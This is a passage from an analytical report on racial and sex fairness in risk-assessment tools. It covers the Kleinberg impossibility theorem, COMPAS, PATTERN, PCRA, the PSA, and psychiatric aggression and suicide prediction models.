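Chouldechova's result concerns people on either side of a cut-off, so one might hope to escape it by giving judges the percentages themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not help. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
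- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a set of scores can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly, giving everyone a score of 0 or 1.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. If the last two conditions hold, x and y are the same in both groups. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

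p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x.

If y is less than 1, dividing gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If y is 1, then x must be 0, and prediction is perfect.

The 1,000 invented defendants in the first section show the conflict. Their scores are perfectly calibrated, but the base rate of rearrest is 34% in group A and 16% in group B. Among people who were not rearrested, the average score is 27% in group A and 15% in group B. Among those who were, it is 47% in group A and 21% in group B.

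Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only when the groups have nearly equal base rates or the tool predicts almost perfectly, which no risk-assessment tool for courts comes close to doing.

The theorem also applies to people's judgements, because it holds however the scores are produced. Suppose a judge's private estimates were well calibrated for Black and white defendants in Broward, but not perfect. Because the base rates differ, the average estimate would have to be higher for Black defendants than for white defendants among those who would not reoffend, among those who would, or among both. ProPublica's finding is therefore not, on its own, a reason to prefer judges to COMPAS.

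### Do unequal error rates make a tool unfair?

The mathematics does not show which condition matters. ProPublica's article suggests an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A higher-risk label harms a defendant, for instance by making detention more likely.
2. Someone who is not going to reoffend has done nothing to deserve that harm.
3. People who are equally undeserving of a harm should run the same risk of suffering it, whatever their race.
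4. In Broward, 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend got the label, and 23.5% of the white ones.
5. So the labels were unfair to Black defendants.

The first premise depends on what a court does with the label. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule that adds a fixed penalty for everyone labelled high risk. Under this rule, the average extra punishment for non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate, compared with those in the other group, is the penalty multiplied by the gap between the two rates. If the penalty were 12 months, Black defendants in Broward who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not. If a high score led to a place on a treatment programme instead, the same gap would benefit Black defendants.

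Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. It compares people by what they later did, which no court can know when it decides. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that courts should instead treat people alike if they are equally risky on the evidence available at the time. A court that does this will usually have unequal error rates, because those rates depend on how risk is spread within each group. If more people in one group are above the cut-off, more of its non-reoffenders will be above it too, even if every score is accurate. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

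The invented defendants show how misleading the rates can be. With a cut-off of 30%, the false positive rate is 36% in group A and 7% in group B. If the police arrest another 200 members of group A, each with a 10% risk of rearrest, for minor offences, none of them reaches the cut-off and 180 are not rearrested. Group A's false positive rate falls to 24%. The tool appears fairer, although no one it flagged before is better off and the police have arrested 200 more people.

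A court that insisted on similar rates would also have to treat equally risky people differently. A cut-off of 50% for group A and 30% for group B brings the false positive rates close together, at 9% and 7%. With those cut-offs, the court would detain a member of group B with a 40% risk but release a member of group A with the same risk.

This objection is right that unequal false positive rates are not evidence that a tool has misjudged anyone. But the rates measure whom its mistakes harm, and a county might reasonably consider that when deciding what a high score should lead to, or whether to use scores at all.

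The objection also weakens Northpointe's defence, because predictive parity depends on the spread of risk in the same way. At the 30% cut-off, 52% of those flagged in group A were rearrested, compared with 40% of those flagged in group B, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated.

Calibration at every score avoids that problem, but Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that it is a weak guarantee. They describe a bank that wants to turn away minority applicants, so it scores everyone by neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. If white and minority residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can still refuse creditworthy people because of where they live. Flores and colleagues' test would not have caught such a scheme. Ruling it out would require checking whether COMPAS omits information that would separate the safer Black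 defendants from the riskier ones.

Chouldechova compared Black and white defendants who did not reoffend and who had the same age, sex, number of past offences and seriousness of charge. The odds that COMPAS had rated them above 4 were still 1.72 times as high for the Black defendants. Infra-marginality could explain this only through a difference that those facts do not capture, and outsiders cannot easily identify that difference while the formula is secret.

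### What if the base rates are wrong?

The base rates used so far are rates of arrest, which can differ between groups that offend equally often. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* makes this point in reply to the company's defenders, and also uses causal methods to argue that race itself raises COMPAS scores. It says that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. That goes too far, since surveys of victims and offenders provide some evidence, but no such survey covers the defendants in Broward.

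The two groups could have reoffended equally often only if police caught Black reoffenders about 1.3 times as often as white ones. That difference is plausible for minor crimes, which ProPublica counted as reoffending.

Suppose unequal policing explains the whole gap in recorded reoffending between Black and white defendants. For simplicity, suppose also that police caught every Black reoffender, and that the white reoffenders they missed had the same mix of scores as those they caught. About 300 of the white defendants counted as non-reoffenders then did reoffend, and COMPAS had labelled roughly half of them higher-risk. Reclassifying them lowers the white false positive rate from 23.5% to about 16%, compared with 44.9% for Black defendants. The higher-risk label would have been right for 77% of the white defendants who received it and 63% of the Black defendants who did. COMPAS would then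 fail both Northpointe's test and ProPublica's, and base rates could not explain the failures because they would be the same for both groups.

The reply is weaker for violent crime. The recorded rate of violent reoffending was about 1.5 times as high among Black defendants as among white defendants, and the gap in false positive rates was about as wide as for crime in general. But in the 16 states that Fogliato and colleagues studied, police were less likely to arrest a violent offender who was Black than one who was white. If that was also true in Broward, the records understate the difference in violent reoffending.

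Chouldechova warns that undetected crime could mislead either side. In 2015, American police solved only 46% of the violent crimes they knew about and 19.4% of the property crimes. Many people whom ProPublica counted as wrongly labelled may have reoffended without being caught. Without separate evidence of what the Broward defendants did, the error rates and calibration figures can show only how COMPAS performed at predicting arrests, not whether it was fair in predicting crime.

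### COMPAS against 400 lay people

Two years after ProPublica's article, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used the same data to test how accurately COMPAS predicted reoffending. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward and guessed whether each would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of past adult and juvenile offences. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

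In US courts, expert evidence must help the judge or jury. According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, several commentators cite Dressel and Farid to argue that risk-assessment tools are no more accurate than lay people.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that Dressel and Farid's test had been too easy for the humans. The descriptions contained only a few facts, most of which predict reoffending well, while a judge also has to deal with long reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner. Participants learned after each guess whether they had been right, which judges rarely find out. Nearly half of the defendants had reoffended, so participants did not have to allow for reoffending being rare.

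The researchers repeated the experiment with 645 people and changed these features one at a time. Under the original conditions, participants were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%, almost the same result as before. A simple formula they fitted to the same few facts was right 68% of the time, so COMPAS's other inputs gave it no visible advantage in Broward. However, the formula had the benefit of being fitted to local cases.

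Participants did much worse on violent reoffending, which occurred in 11% of cases. They were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, compared with 89% for COMPAS. They predicted violence too often, even though they had been told the base rate repeatedly. COMPAS did no better than predicting that no one would be violent, which would also have been right 89% of the time.

Ranking people by risk is a fairer test. Lin and colleagues took records from two other states that used the LSI-R, a rival tool covering matters such as work and drug use, and gave some participants ten extra facts about each person. In one state, the half that participants considered riskiest included 58% of the people who later went back to prison, compared with 50% expected from picking at random. The riskiest half by LSI-R score included 74%. In the other state, the LSI-R did only slightly better than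 participants, with 62% compared with 57%. The extra facts improved the rankings produced by the researchers' own formula but made little difference to the participants' rankings.

These experiments are evidence against the claim that anybody can predict reoffending as well as a tool can. The participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes reading summaries on a website, so the experiments do not compare tools with judges. Accuracy also does not settle the dispute that ProPublica began, because two equally accurate predictors can make mistakes about very different people.

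## Error rates in other criminal-justice tools

Angwin and colleagues found that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Its higher-risk label was correct about equally often for both groups. Other tools also have unequal false positive rates, but their calibration varies by place and type of crime, so a score can overstate Black people's risk in one setting and understate it in another.

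### PATTERN in federal prisons

US federal prisons score prisoners with PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), and the score affects how soon they get out. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit a month towards leaving prison early. Those who stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments earn another 5 days a month, or about two months for each year served. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that prisoners at medium or high risk must petition the warden before they can use their credits.

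The latest revalidation of PATTERN is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. PATTERN did not exist while they were in prison, so the researchers calculated the scores from old records, and the scores could not have influenced anyone's release. The study defines general reoffending as any new arrest, apart from minor traffic offences, or any return to federal custody within three years. The table gives the results for men and counts medium and high scores as "higher risk", as the prison service does.

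| Men | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | Risk compared with white men on the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 19% | 37% | 72% | – |
| Black | 50% | 41% | 23% | 66% | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic | 42% | 23% | 39% | 66% | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American | 72% | 41% | 25% | 83% | 12.5 points higher |
| Asian | 28% | 12% | 37% | 67% | 9.3 points lower |

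Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN gave Black men a higher-risk label about twice as often as white men, much as with COMPAS. But its higher-risk label was also wrong more often for Black men, so the tool fails both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's.

Base rates explain less of the gap than they did for COMPAS. If Black men had their own base rate but the white men's false negative rate and share of correct labels, Chouldechova's formula would give them a false positive rate of 25%. Their actual rate was 41%.

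PATTERN underestimates the risk that Native American men will reoffend. Among those it labelled lower risk, 53% reoffended. Their false positive rate is nevertheless as high as Black men's.

PATTERN's separate violence score is too low for Black men, while its general score is too high. Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same violence score to have a new arrest for violence, but they had a higher false positive rate (47% compared with 29%). A summary of earlier reviews by the National Institute of Justice also reports that some general scores were too high for Black prisoners and some violence scores were too low.

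Both errors could be larger if measured against actual crime, because arrest records may overstate minor offending by Black people and understate their violent offending.

The overprediction persisted after the tool was rebuilt. Reviewers found scoring and coding mistakes in 2021, and the Justice Department reconstructed the formulas and adopted version 1.3 in 2022. NPR reported that mathematical mistakes and other flaws had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category (Connecticut Public, 2022). Correcting them neither created nor eliminated the racial differences. For Black women, the overprediction of general reoffending grew from 6.9 points among people released in 2018 to 7.9 among those released in 2019.

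The law professor Melissa Hamilton told NPR that a tool using criminal history, prison discipline and education is "almost inevitably going to have disparities" unless its developers correct for bias in those systems. That explains why Black prisoners score higher on average, but not why their scores are too high. If police arrested Black people too readily both before and after prison, their scores and their rearrest rates would both rise. The National Institute of Justice suggests that arrest rates may have changed over time, but that can't fully explain the high scores, because PATTERN already overpredicted for Black women in the data its developers used.

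In April 2022 the attorney general moved the cut-offs for general reoffending, which narrowed the racial gap in who counts as low risk. The overprediction remained, because moving a cut-off does not change what a given score means. The Federal Bureau of Prisons is working with the University of California, Berkeley, to find out whether the tool could predict new convictions instead of arrests. Version 1.3 was still the latest when GAO reported in January 2026. The bureau's policy *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (May 2026) still requires a risk assessment.

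### The Post Conviction Risk Assessment

Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to help decide how closely to supervise people after a conviction. In *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016), Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp studied 34,794 of these people, using later arrest as the outcome label. Black and white people with the same PCRA score had essentially the same chance of arrest, which is not true of PATTERN scores.

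Black people scored higher than white people on average, by about a third of a standard deviation. This gap is modest, since a randomly chosen Black person would outscore a randomly chosen white person about 60% of the time. Criminal history accounted for roughly two thirds of the gap. Even so, a gap of this kind usually means more false positives among Black people when the same cut-off is used for both groups.

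### One pretrial tool, two populations

Hamilton (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race*, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the points table from the first section, on two samples of released defendants. One sample was 36,298 people in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and 82% of them were Black. The other was 161,330 people across Kentucky, 83% of them white. The outcome label was any new arrest before trial. Hamilton grouped the PSA's six scores into low (1–2), medium (3–4) and high (5–6), and counted only a high score as a prediction of arrest.

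| | Cook County, white | Cook County, Black | Kentucky, white | Kentucky, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 13.2% | 19.9% | 10.7% | 11.1% |
| New arrest, low score | 8.6% | 14.2% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| New arrest, medium score | 16.1% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| New arrest, high score | 23.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| False positive rate | 8.0% | 11.5% | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| False negative rate | 83.7% | 83.8% | 79.8% | 69.5% |
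| AUC | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The PSA slightly overstated the risk from Black defendants in Kentucky and clearly understated it in Cook County, especially at low scores. In both places, the false positive rate, measured among defendants who were not rearrested, was higher for Black defendants.

In Kentucky, the PSA had unequal error rates for Black and white defendants even though both groups had new arrests about equally often. A high score was also right about equally often in both groups, but the PSA gave one to 16% of Black defendants and 10% of white defendants. It therefore caught a larger share of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, and wrongly flagged a larger share of those who did not.

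The same label also corresponds to different rates of new arrest in different places. Daniel, the invented defendant in the first section, scored 4, which is medium. In Kentucky that corresponds to a 12% or 13% chance of a new arrest, and in Cook County to 16% if he is white and 22% if he is Black. Black defendants with low scores in Cook County had new arrests more often than any group with medium scores in Kentucky.

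The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did poorly at ranking people by risk in both Kentucky and Cook County, and at least 74% of those with high scores had no new arrest. It probably did better in Kentucky partly because its developers had adjusted it there. Hamilton's study has weaknesses that could make the PSA look worse than it is. Judges had seen the scores and kept about a quarter of the Cook County defendants in jail, so the study could not observe what those people would have done if released. Closer supervision may also have prevented some arrests among people with high scores, and Hamilton could not follow everyone for the same length of time.

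### Should tools score women separately?

PATTERN has separate formulas and cut-offs for men and women. The table shows how they performed for general reoffending.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47% | 31% |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 31% | 34% |
| Reoffended, medium risk | 59% | 56% |
| Reoffended, high risk | 78% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 29% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 64% |

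Among people who did not reoffend, men were nearly three times as likely as women to have a higher-risk label. Few people would call this bias against men, because the labels mean roughly the same for both sexes and far fewer women score above the cut-off. Anyone who treats unequal false positive rates as proof of racial bias needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to sex. They might answer that racial gaps in arrests partly reflect unjust policing, but that argument concerns the arrest records rather than the error rates.

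The best argument for scoring men and women separately is that tools otherwise overstate women's risk. In *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning* (2016), Skeem, John Monahan and Lowenkamp tested this on 14,310 people. The PCRA, which leaves out sex, ranked both men and women well by risk, but its scores overstated women's chance of arrest. Treating the sexes identically could therefore mean supervising women more strictly than their risk justifies.

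Separate formulas for men and women can also give the same fact different weights. *Tailoring to a mandate* (Hamilton et al., 2022) describes how researchers built PATTERN with separate formulas, using the records of 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015. In the current version, a high-school qualification takes 6 points off a woman's general score but only 2 off a man's.

The drawback of scoring women separately is that developers have data on fewer women than men. Only 285 of the 5,157 women in the latest revalidation had a new arrest for violence. PATTERN missed 76% of them, and only 18% of the women it rated higher risk for violence had such an arrest. A violence score this weak is poor grounds for withholding credits from women.

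Separate scoring has not protected Black women either. They reoffended less often than white women (27% compared with 34%), but their average score was almost the same and their false positive rate was slightly higher (13% compared with 11%). A higher rate of reoffending therefore cannot explain the difference in false positive rates.

### How much should youth count?

PATTERN weights age heavily. A man under 26 gets 35 points towards his general score for age, while a man over 60 gets none. Medium risk starts at 40. PATTERN also scores criminal history, using the points federal courts assign to a person's record. Someone with 10 to 12 of those court points gets 32 points in PATTERN. A 24-year-old with almost no record can therefore score higher than a 61-year-old with a long one.

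The age item also affects the gap between ethnic groups, because the white prisoners were older. The published scoring table and the ages of the men in the sample imply that white men received an average of about 15 points for age, Black men 19 and Hispanic men 21. Age accounts for roughly 4 of the 13 points between the average scores of Black and white men, and criminal history accounts for about half of the 13. Hispanic men scored higher than white men on average, but would score lower without the age item.

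Removing age would cause other errors, since young people reoffend more often. Monahan, Skeem and Lowenkamp found in *Age, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning* (2017) that the PCRA, which gives age little weight, underestimated risk for younger people and overestimated it for older ones. It is harder to say whether 35 points is the right amount, because the PATTERN revalidation reports results by sex and ethnicity but not by age group.

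### How often do reviews find bias?

Lawson and colleagues summarise three earlier reviews of test bias, all broadly favourable to the tools:

- Campbell and Miller looked at 54 studies of tools for young offenders. In the 24 that tested for racial or ethnic differences, the tools predicted reoffending about equally well across groups on average.
- Ahmed and colleagues combined 17 studies of Static-99R, the tool for sexual offences. They found no substantial differences in accuracy between Black, white and Asian people, but some signs that it was less accurate for Indigenous and Hispanic people.
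- Desmarais and colleagues combined 11 studies of six pretrial tools and found similar accuracy across groups on average.

Lawson and colleagues conclude that only a few tools show predictive bias. This finding is more reassuring about ranking than about calibration. PATTERN's AUC for general reoffending was 0.75 for Black men and 0.80 for white men, so it ranks people fairly well within each group, but it overstates the risk from one of the groups. An average across studies can also hide errors in opposite directions, like the PSA's in Cook County and Kentucky.

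Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on whether 13 tools had an unequal impact across racial groups. Ten found that using a tool did not create or worsen racial gaps in legal decisions, eight found that it reduced them, and three found that it had an unequal impact. Only one of those three was high quality. Few of the articles compared decisions before and after a tool's introduction, which the reviewers consider the best method, so these results are weak evidence that the tools are harmless.

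### Why the studies disagree

Researchers use "disparate impact" to describe different findings. Hamilton reports that the PSA has a disparate impact because it gave low scores to 42% of white defendants in Cook County but only 25% of Black defendants. Lawson and colleagues would first ask whether judges treated Black defendants worse with the PSA than without it. The PSA could have a disparate impact in Hamilton's sense without having one in theirs.

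The cut-off can greatly change the size of a gap. The published counts imply that if Hamilton had counted medium scores as predictions of arrest, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, the false positive rates in Cook County would have been about 68% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants, a gap of 19 points instead of 3.5.

The choice of outcome label can reverse a finding of bias. PATTERN's general and violent recidivism scores give opposite results for Black men, so a study that reported only one score could present the tool as biased against them or in their favour.

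In Cook County, Black defendants were rearrested 1.5 times as often as white defendants, while in Kentucky the rates were nearly equal. A tool that assigns points the same way everywhere can't be calibrated to both places. It is not clear how much of the difference comes from behaviour and how much from policing.

Some figures are based on very few people. PATTERN's higher-risk label was right for 10 of 11 Asian women (91%), but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. Only one of the 96 Asian women in the sample had a new arrest for violence, so the AUC of 0.72 for that group is almost uninformative.

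Many researchers also have ties to the tools they test. Lowenkamp helped to develop the PCRA and worked for the federal courts' administrative office, which runs the tool. In 2019, the National Institute of Justice hired Zachary Hamilton, who led the paper on PATTERN's development, and two other researchers. *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023) presents the first external validation of PATTERN, but the Justice Department also pays Labrecque and Hester as reviewers. The PSA's owner said its own tests found no racial problem, but it did not release the data.

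These ties are a reason to publish the data, but not a reason to dismiss the results. The strongest evidence against PATTERN comes from reviewers the government itself paid, who have repeatedly reported that it overpredicts reoffending for Black prisoners. They also published counts detailed enough for outsiders to check the error rates.

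## Predicting aggression and suicide among psychiatric patients

Psychiatric hospitals try to predict both violence towards other people and suicide. Staff may sedate or seclude a patient whom they wrongly expect to be violent, and they may fail to help a patient whose suicide risk they overlook. There is evidence that both mistakes are more common with Black patients.

### Nurses and a model at one Toronto hospital

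Two studies of bias use records from the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, the Toronto hospital where Moscovici and colleagues tested the DASA, a seven-item checklist for aggression. One covers nurses' assessments and the other a machine-learning model.

Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,650 stays by 7,424 acute-care patients between 2016 and 2022. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (2024), all the patients came through the emergency department, and nurses used the DASA to assess their risk of aggression over the next 24 hours. The assessments matched what happened in 76% of cases, most of which were low scores followed by no violence. They were much less accurate for Black patients, people brought in by police and people in supported or unstable housing.

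In the sample that Moscovici and colleagues followed at the same hospital, 83% of patients had no recorded incident, so predicting that nobody would be violent would have been more accurate there than the 76%.

Dharma and colleagues focused mainly on patients whom staff rated high risk but who did not become violent. This outcome was more common among men than women, and among Black, Indigenous and Middle Eastern patients than white patients. When the researchers adjusted for all recorded characteristics at once, in effect comparing patients who were alike in every other recorded respect, the gaps by sex and ethnicity shrank or were no longer statistically significant.

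Other gaps remained. Patients who arrived with the police were 2.14 times as likely as patients who admitted themselves to get a high rating without becoming violent. This was about three times as likely for patients with bipolar disorder, a neurodevelopmental disorder or a neurocognitive disorder (such as dementia) as for patients with depression or anxiety.

*Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* (2026) used records on 17,703 patients and 42,719 days of observation. Its best model, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.812. The model's false positive rate was higher for Black and Middle Eastern patients, men, people admitted by police and people in unstable or supportive housing. Middle Eastern men had the highest rate of any combination of ethnicity and sex.

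### What adjustment does to the ethnic gap

Ethnicity could still have made a difference to patients, despite the adjusted results for the nurses. Suppose nurses wrongly flag 40% of the patients whom police bring in and 20% of everyone else, whatever their ethnicity. If police bring in 60% of Black patients and 20% of white patients, the nurses will wrongly flag 32% of Black patients and 24% of white patients. Adjusting for police admission removes this gap from the results, because the nurses treat Black and white patients the same if they arrived the same way, but Black patients still get a third more false alarms.

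These invented nurses are unbiased in the causal sense, but they pass on whatever led the police to bring in more Black patients. Dharma and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the real data and name police admission, housing and severe mental illness as the main drivers of the ethnic gaps.

The researchers' adjustment for diagnosis could also hide some bias, because clinicians may diagnose some illnesses too readily in Black patients. If they do, part of the gap that diagnosis seems to explain comes from earlier misdiagnoses of the same patients.

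The figure for police admission is ambiguous too. Although the DASA has no item for how a patient arrived, nurses may see the same behaviour as more threatening in someone who came with the police. The researchers worry about this and object to clinicians "using police apprehension as a cue". But police may also bring in people who really are more agitated. If so, even accurate ratings would produce more false alarms among them, because more of them would score above the cut-off. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask nurses to rate recordings of patients without telling the nurses how each patient had arrived.

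### Why this is not a contest between nurses and the model

The two studies don't show that the model was more ethnically biased than the nurses. The nurses' ethnic gaps shrank only after adjustment for police admission, housing, diagnosis and other characteristics, and the model's gaps were not adjusted. Before adjustment, the nurses' false alarms also fell more heavily on men and on Black and Middle Eastern patients.

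The study of the model also covers more than twice as many patients. It compares false positive rates, which change with the cut-off, while Dharma and colleagues report risk ratios, which compare one group with another.

Comparing AUCs cannot settle the question either. The model's AUC of 0.812 is higher than the 0.75 that Moscovici and colleagues found for the DASA on acute units, but they counted only each patient's first violent incident.

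Researchers at Waypoint, another psychiatric hospital in Ontario, did test a model and the DASA on the same patients. In *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events*, Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues report an AUC of 0.81 for their neural network and 0.61 for the DASA. The comparison is unfair to the DASA because the outcome label included self-harm and suicide attempts, which the DASA is not designed to predict. The researchers also reduced its eight possible scores to "at risk" and "no risk", which usually lowers an AUC.

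A fair comparison would have nurses and a model assess the same patients on the same days, using the same definition of aggression and flagging the same number of people. Until someone runs one, the Toronto studies show at most that the model did not eliminate gaps that also appear in the nurses' ratings.

### When a correct warning looks false

Treatment distorts all these error rates, because a correct warning counts as a false positive if staff prevent the violence. Moscovici and colleagues found that 59% of patients with high DASA scores received unscheduled medication for agitation or aggression, compared with 14% of those with low scores. They allowed for medication in part of their analysis, but had no data on other responses, such as a nurse calming the patient down.

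Suppose a tool gives 100 high scores and 900 low ones. Without treatment, violence would follow 20 of the high scores and 10 of the low ones. Staff treat only patients with high scores. The table shows how the recorded accuracy of these scores changes with the number of incidents that treatment prevents.

| | None prevented | 5 prevented | 15 prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores followed by violence | 20% | 15% | 5% |
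| False positive rate | 8.2% | 8.7% | 9.6% |
| False negative rate | 33% | 40% | 67% |

A tool that predicts violence looks less accurate when staff succeed in preventing it. In Toronto, violence followed only about 5% of even the highest DASA scores, and nobody knows how much higher that figure would have been if staff had not intervened.

Treatment can also make the scores look biased. If staff prevent 15 of 20 correctly predicted incidents in one group and 5 of 20 in another, high scores will seem to be right three times as often in the second group, although they were equally accurate in both. The false positive rate changes much less, because most patients are not violent anyway. Unequal treatment could therefore explain a small gap in false positive rates, but probably not a large one.

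Staff may well treat groups differently. MDedge describes a US study by Sonali Singal and colleagues, which found that Black psychiatric inpatients were more likely to be restrained, and for longer. The researchers used DASA scores to adjust for differences in aggression but could not adjust for the severity of symptoms. If nurses score Black patients too high on the DASA, adjusting for those scores will understate the gap in restraint.

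A false warning can also look correct. Moscovici and colleagues counted seclusion or restraint as a violent incident if staff gave harm to others as the reason. This catches assaults that nobody reported. But if a nurse expects violence from a patient and restrains him before he does anything, the restraint may count as the violence the nurse predicted.

### Suicide models that miss Black and American Indian patients

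The main concern in predicting suicide is that a model will overlook people at risk. In 2021, Yates Coley and other researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health-care organisation, tested two models on nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits, as Jessica Kent reports in *Suicide Risk Prediction Models Could Perpetuate Racial Disparities*. The models, a logistic regression and a random forest, used diagnoses, prescriptions, past suicide attempts and answers to a depression questionnaire to predict suicide within 90 days of a visit.

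The researchers fitted the models to half of the patients and tested them on the other half. The table shows what the false negative rates would be if a clinic treated the 10% of visits with the highest scores as high risk.

| Patients | Visits followed by suicide, per 10,000 | Missed by the regression | Missed by the random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.65 | 37.8% | 47.2% |
| Black | 0.56 | 90.0% | 93.3% |
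| Ethnicity not recorded | 5.71 | 72.5% | 70.7% |

The lower suicide rate among Black patients explains some of the gap, since a single cut-off identifies fewer people in a lower-risk group. But the models also did a poor job of ranking Black patients by risk, which a low suicide rate does not explain.

The regression's AUC was 0.83 for white patients but 0.60 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, which is not much better than guessing. A difference in base rates doesn't explain this gap, because the suicide rate among American Indian and Alaska Native patients (2.18 per 10,000 visits) was close to that of white patients.

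Patients with no recorded ethnicity had the highest suicide rate, and the models also performed poorly for them. A bias audit that drops patients with missing ethnicity data would leave out the group at greatest risk.

Some of these figures are based on few deaths. In the full data, suicide followed only 65 visits by Black patients and 21 by American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and the test used about half of the data. The regression's false negative rate for Black patients could plausibly be from 77% to 100%, though even 77% would be about twice the rate for white patients.

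According to Kent, the researchers suspect that gaps in care and diagnosis leave less information about risk in the records of Black and American Indian patients. Officials may also record some of their suicides as accidents.

Separate evidence suggests that death records are less reliable for Black people. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* examined 105,946 US deaths between 2003 and 2005 that officials had recorded either as suicide or as an injury of undetermined intent. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of an "undetermined" verdict were 2.38 times as high for Black people as for white people. Not all undetermined deaths are suicides, but when one is, a test of a model's predictions will count a correct warning as a false alarm, and a model trained on the record will be trained to treat that patient as safe.

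### Later tests

More recent results are better for American Indian patients. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024) tested two existing models on 16,835 patients of an Indian Health Service unit in the US Southwest, with the approval of the White Mountain Apache Tribe. About 85% were American Indian or Alaska Native.

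A regression from the Mental Health Research Network predicted suicide attempts within 90 days with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for a random forest from Vanderbilt University and 0.66 for existing screening, which combined questionnaires with records of suicidal thoughts and past attempts. The screening also missed every patient who later died by suicide, though the data included only 37 such deaths.

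The Network's model did well even though American Indian and Alaska Native patients made only about 1% of the visits in its original test sample. A group's small share of the data therefore doesn't always make a model perform poorly for that group. The researchers suspect the choice of inputs mattered more. The Network's model uses a limited set of known risk factors, such as depression, drug misuse and past attempts. Vanderbilt's uses more than 700 inputs, many of them counts of billing and administrative codes, which vary with how a hospital works. Body mass index was its third most important input at Vanderbilt but ranked 810th at the new site.

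The percentages from the Network's model were wrong until the researchers recalibrated them, and its AUC overstates its advantage over screening. Screening flagged 37% of the visits that came before a suicide attempt, and staff would have to evaluate 39 flagged visits to find one of them. To find about the same share with the model, they would have to evaluate 50, though the difference could be due to chance. The model's advantage is that a hospital can lower the cut-off to find 70% of these visits, which the existing screening can't do, but staff would then have to evaluate 123 flagged visits for each correct warning.

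Later evidence on Black patients is mixed. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* tested a model on adolescents, including 200 Black adolescents who attempted suicide. Its AUC was 0.79 for Black adolescents and 0.82 for white ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports that some models identified no Black patients who attempted suicide, but one of its test groups contained only one such patient and another contained only twelve.

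### A missed suicide risk and a false label of dangerousness

An unfair risk score can deny a patient help if it is too low, or lead to restraint if it is too high. Someone wrongly flagged for suicide risk usually receives an unnecessary phone call or a conversation about safety, but staff may lock someone wrongly flagged as dangerous in a room. A hospital can therefore reasonably accept far more false alarms about suicide than about violence, provided that it responds to suicide alerts mildly and does not hold patients in hospital against their will.

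The same false negative rate also has different consequences for suicide and aggression. Black patients lose a chance of help when a model misses their suicide risk. Missed aggression puts nurses and other patients most at risk, while the patient may avoid an unwanted injection.

Dolatabadi and colleagues' model at Waypoint predicts whether a patient will have any adverse event, from self-harm to aggression, in the next 24 hours. It missed 84% of events among Black patients and 62% among white patients, but these results are hard to interpret because they combine different outcomes. If the extra missed events were mostly self-harm, the model deprived Black patients of protection, but if they were mostly aggression, it may have spared some of them sedation. A hospital would need separate results for each outcome before using the model. It would also need more cases, since the test data included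 only 73 Black patients.

### Which models hospitals use

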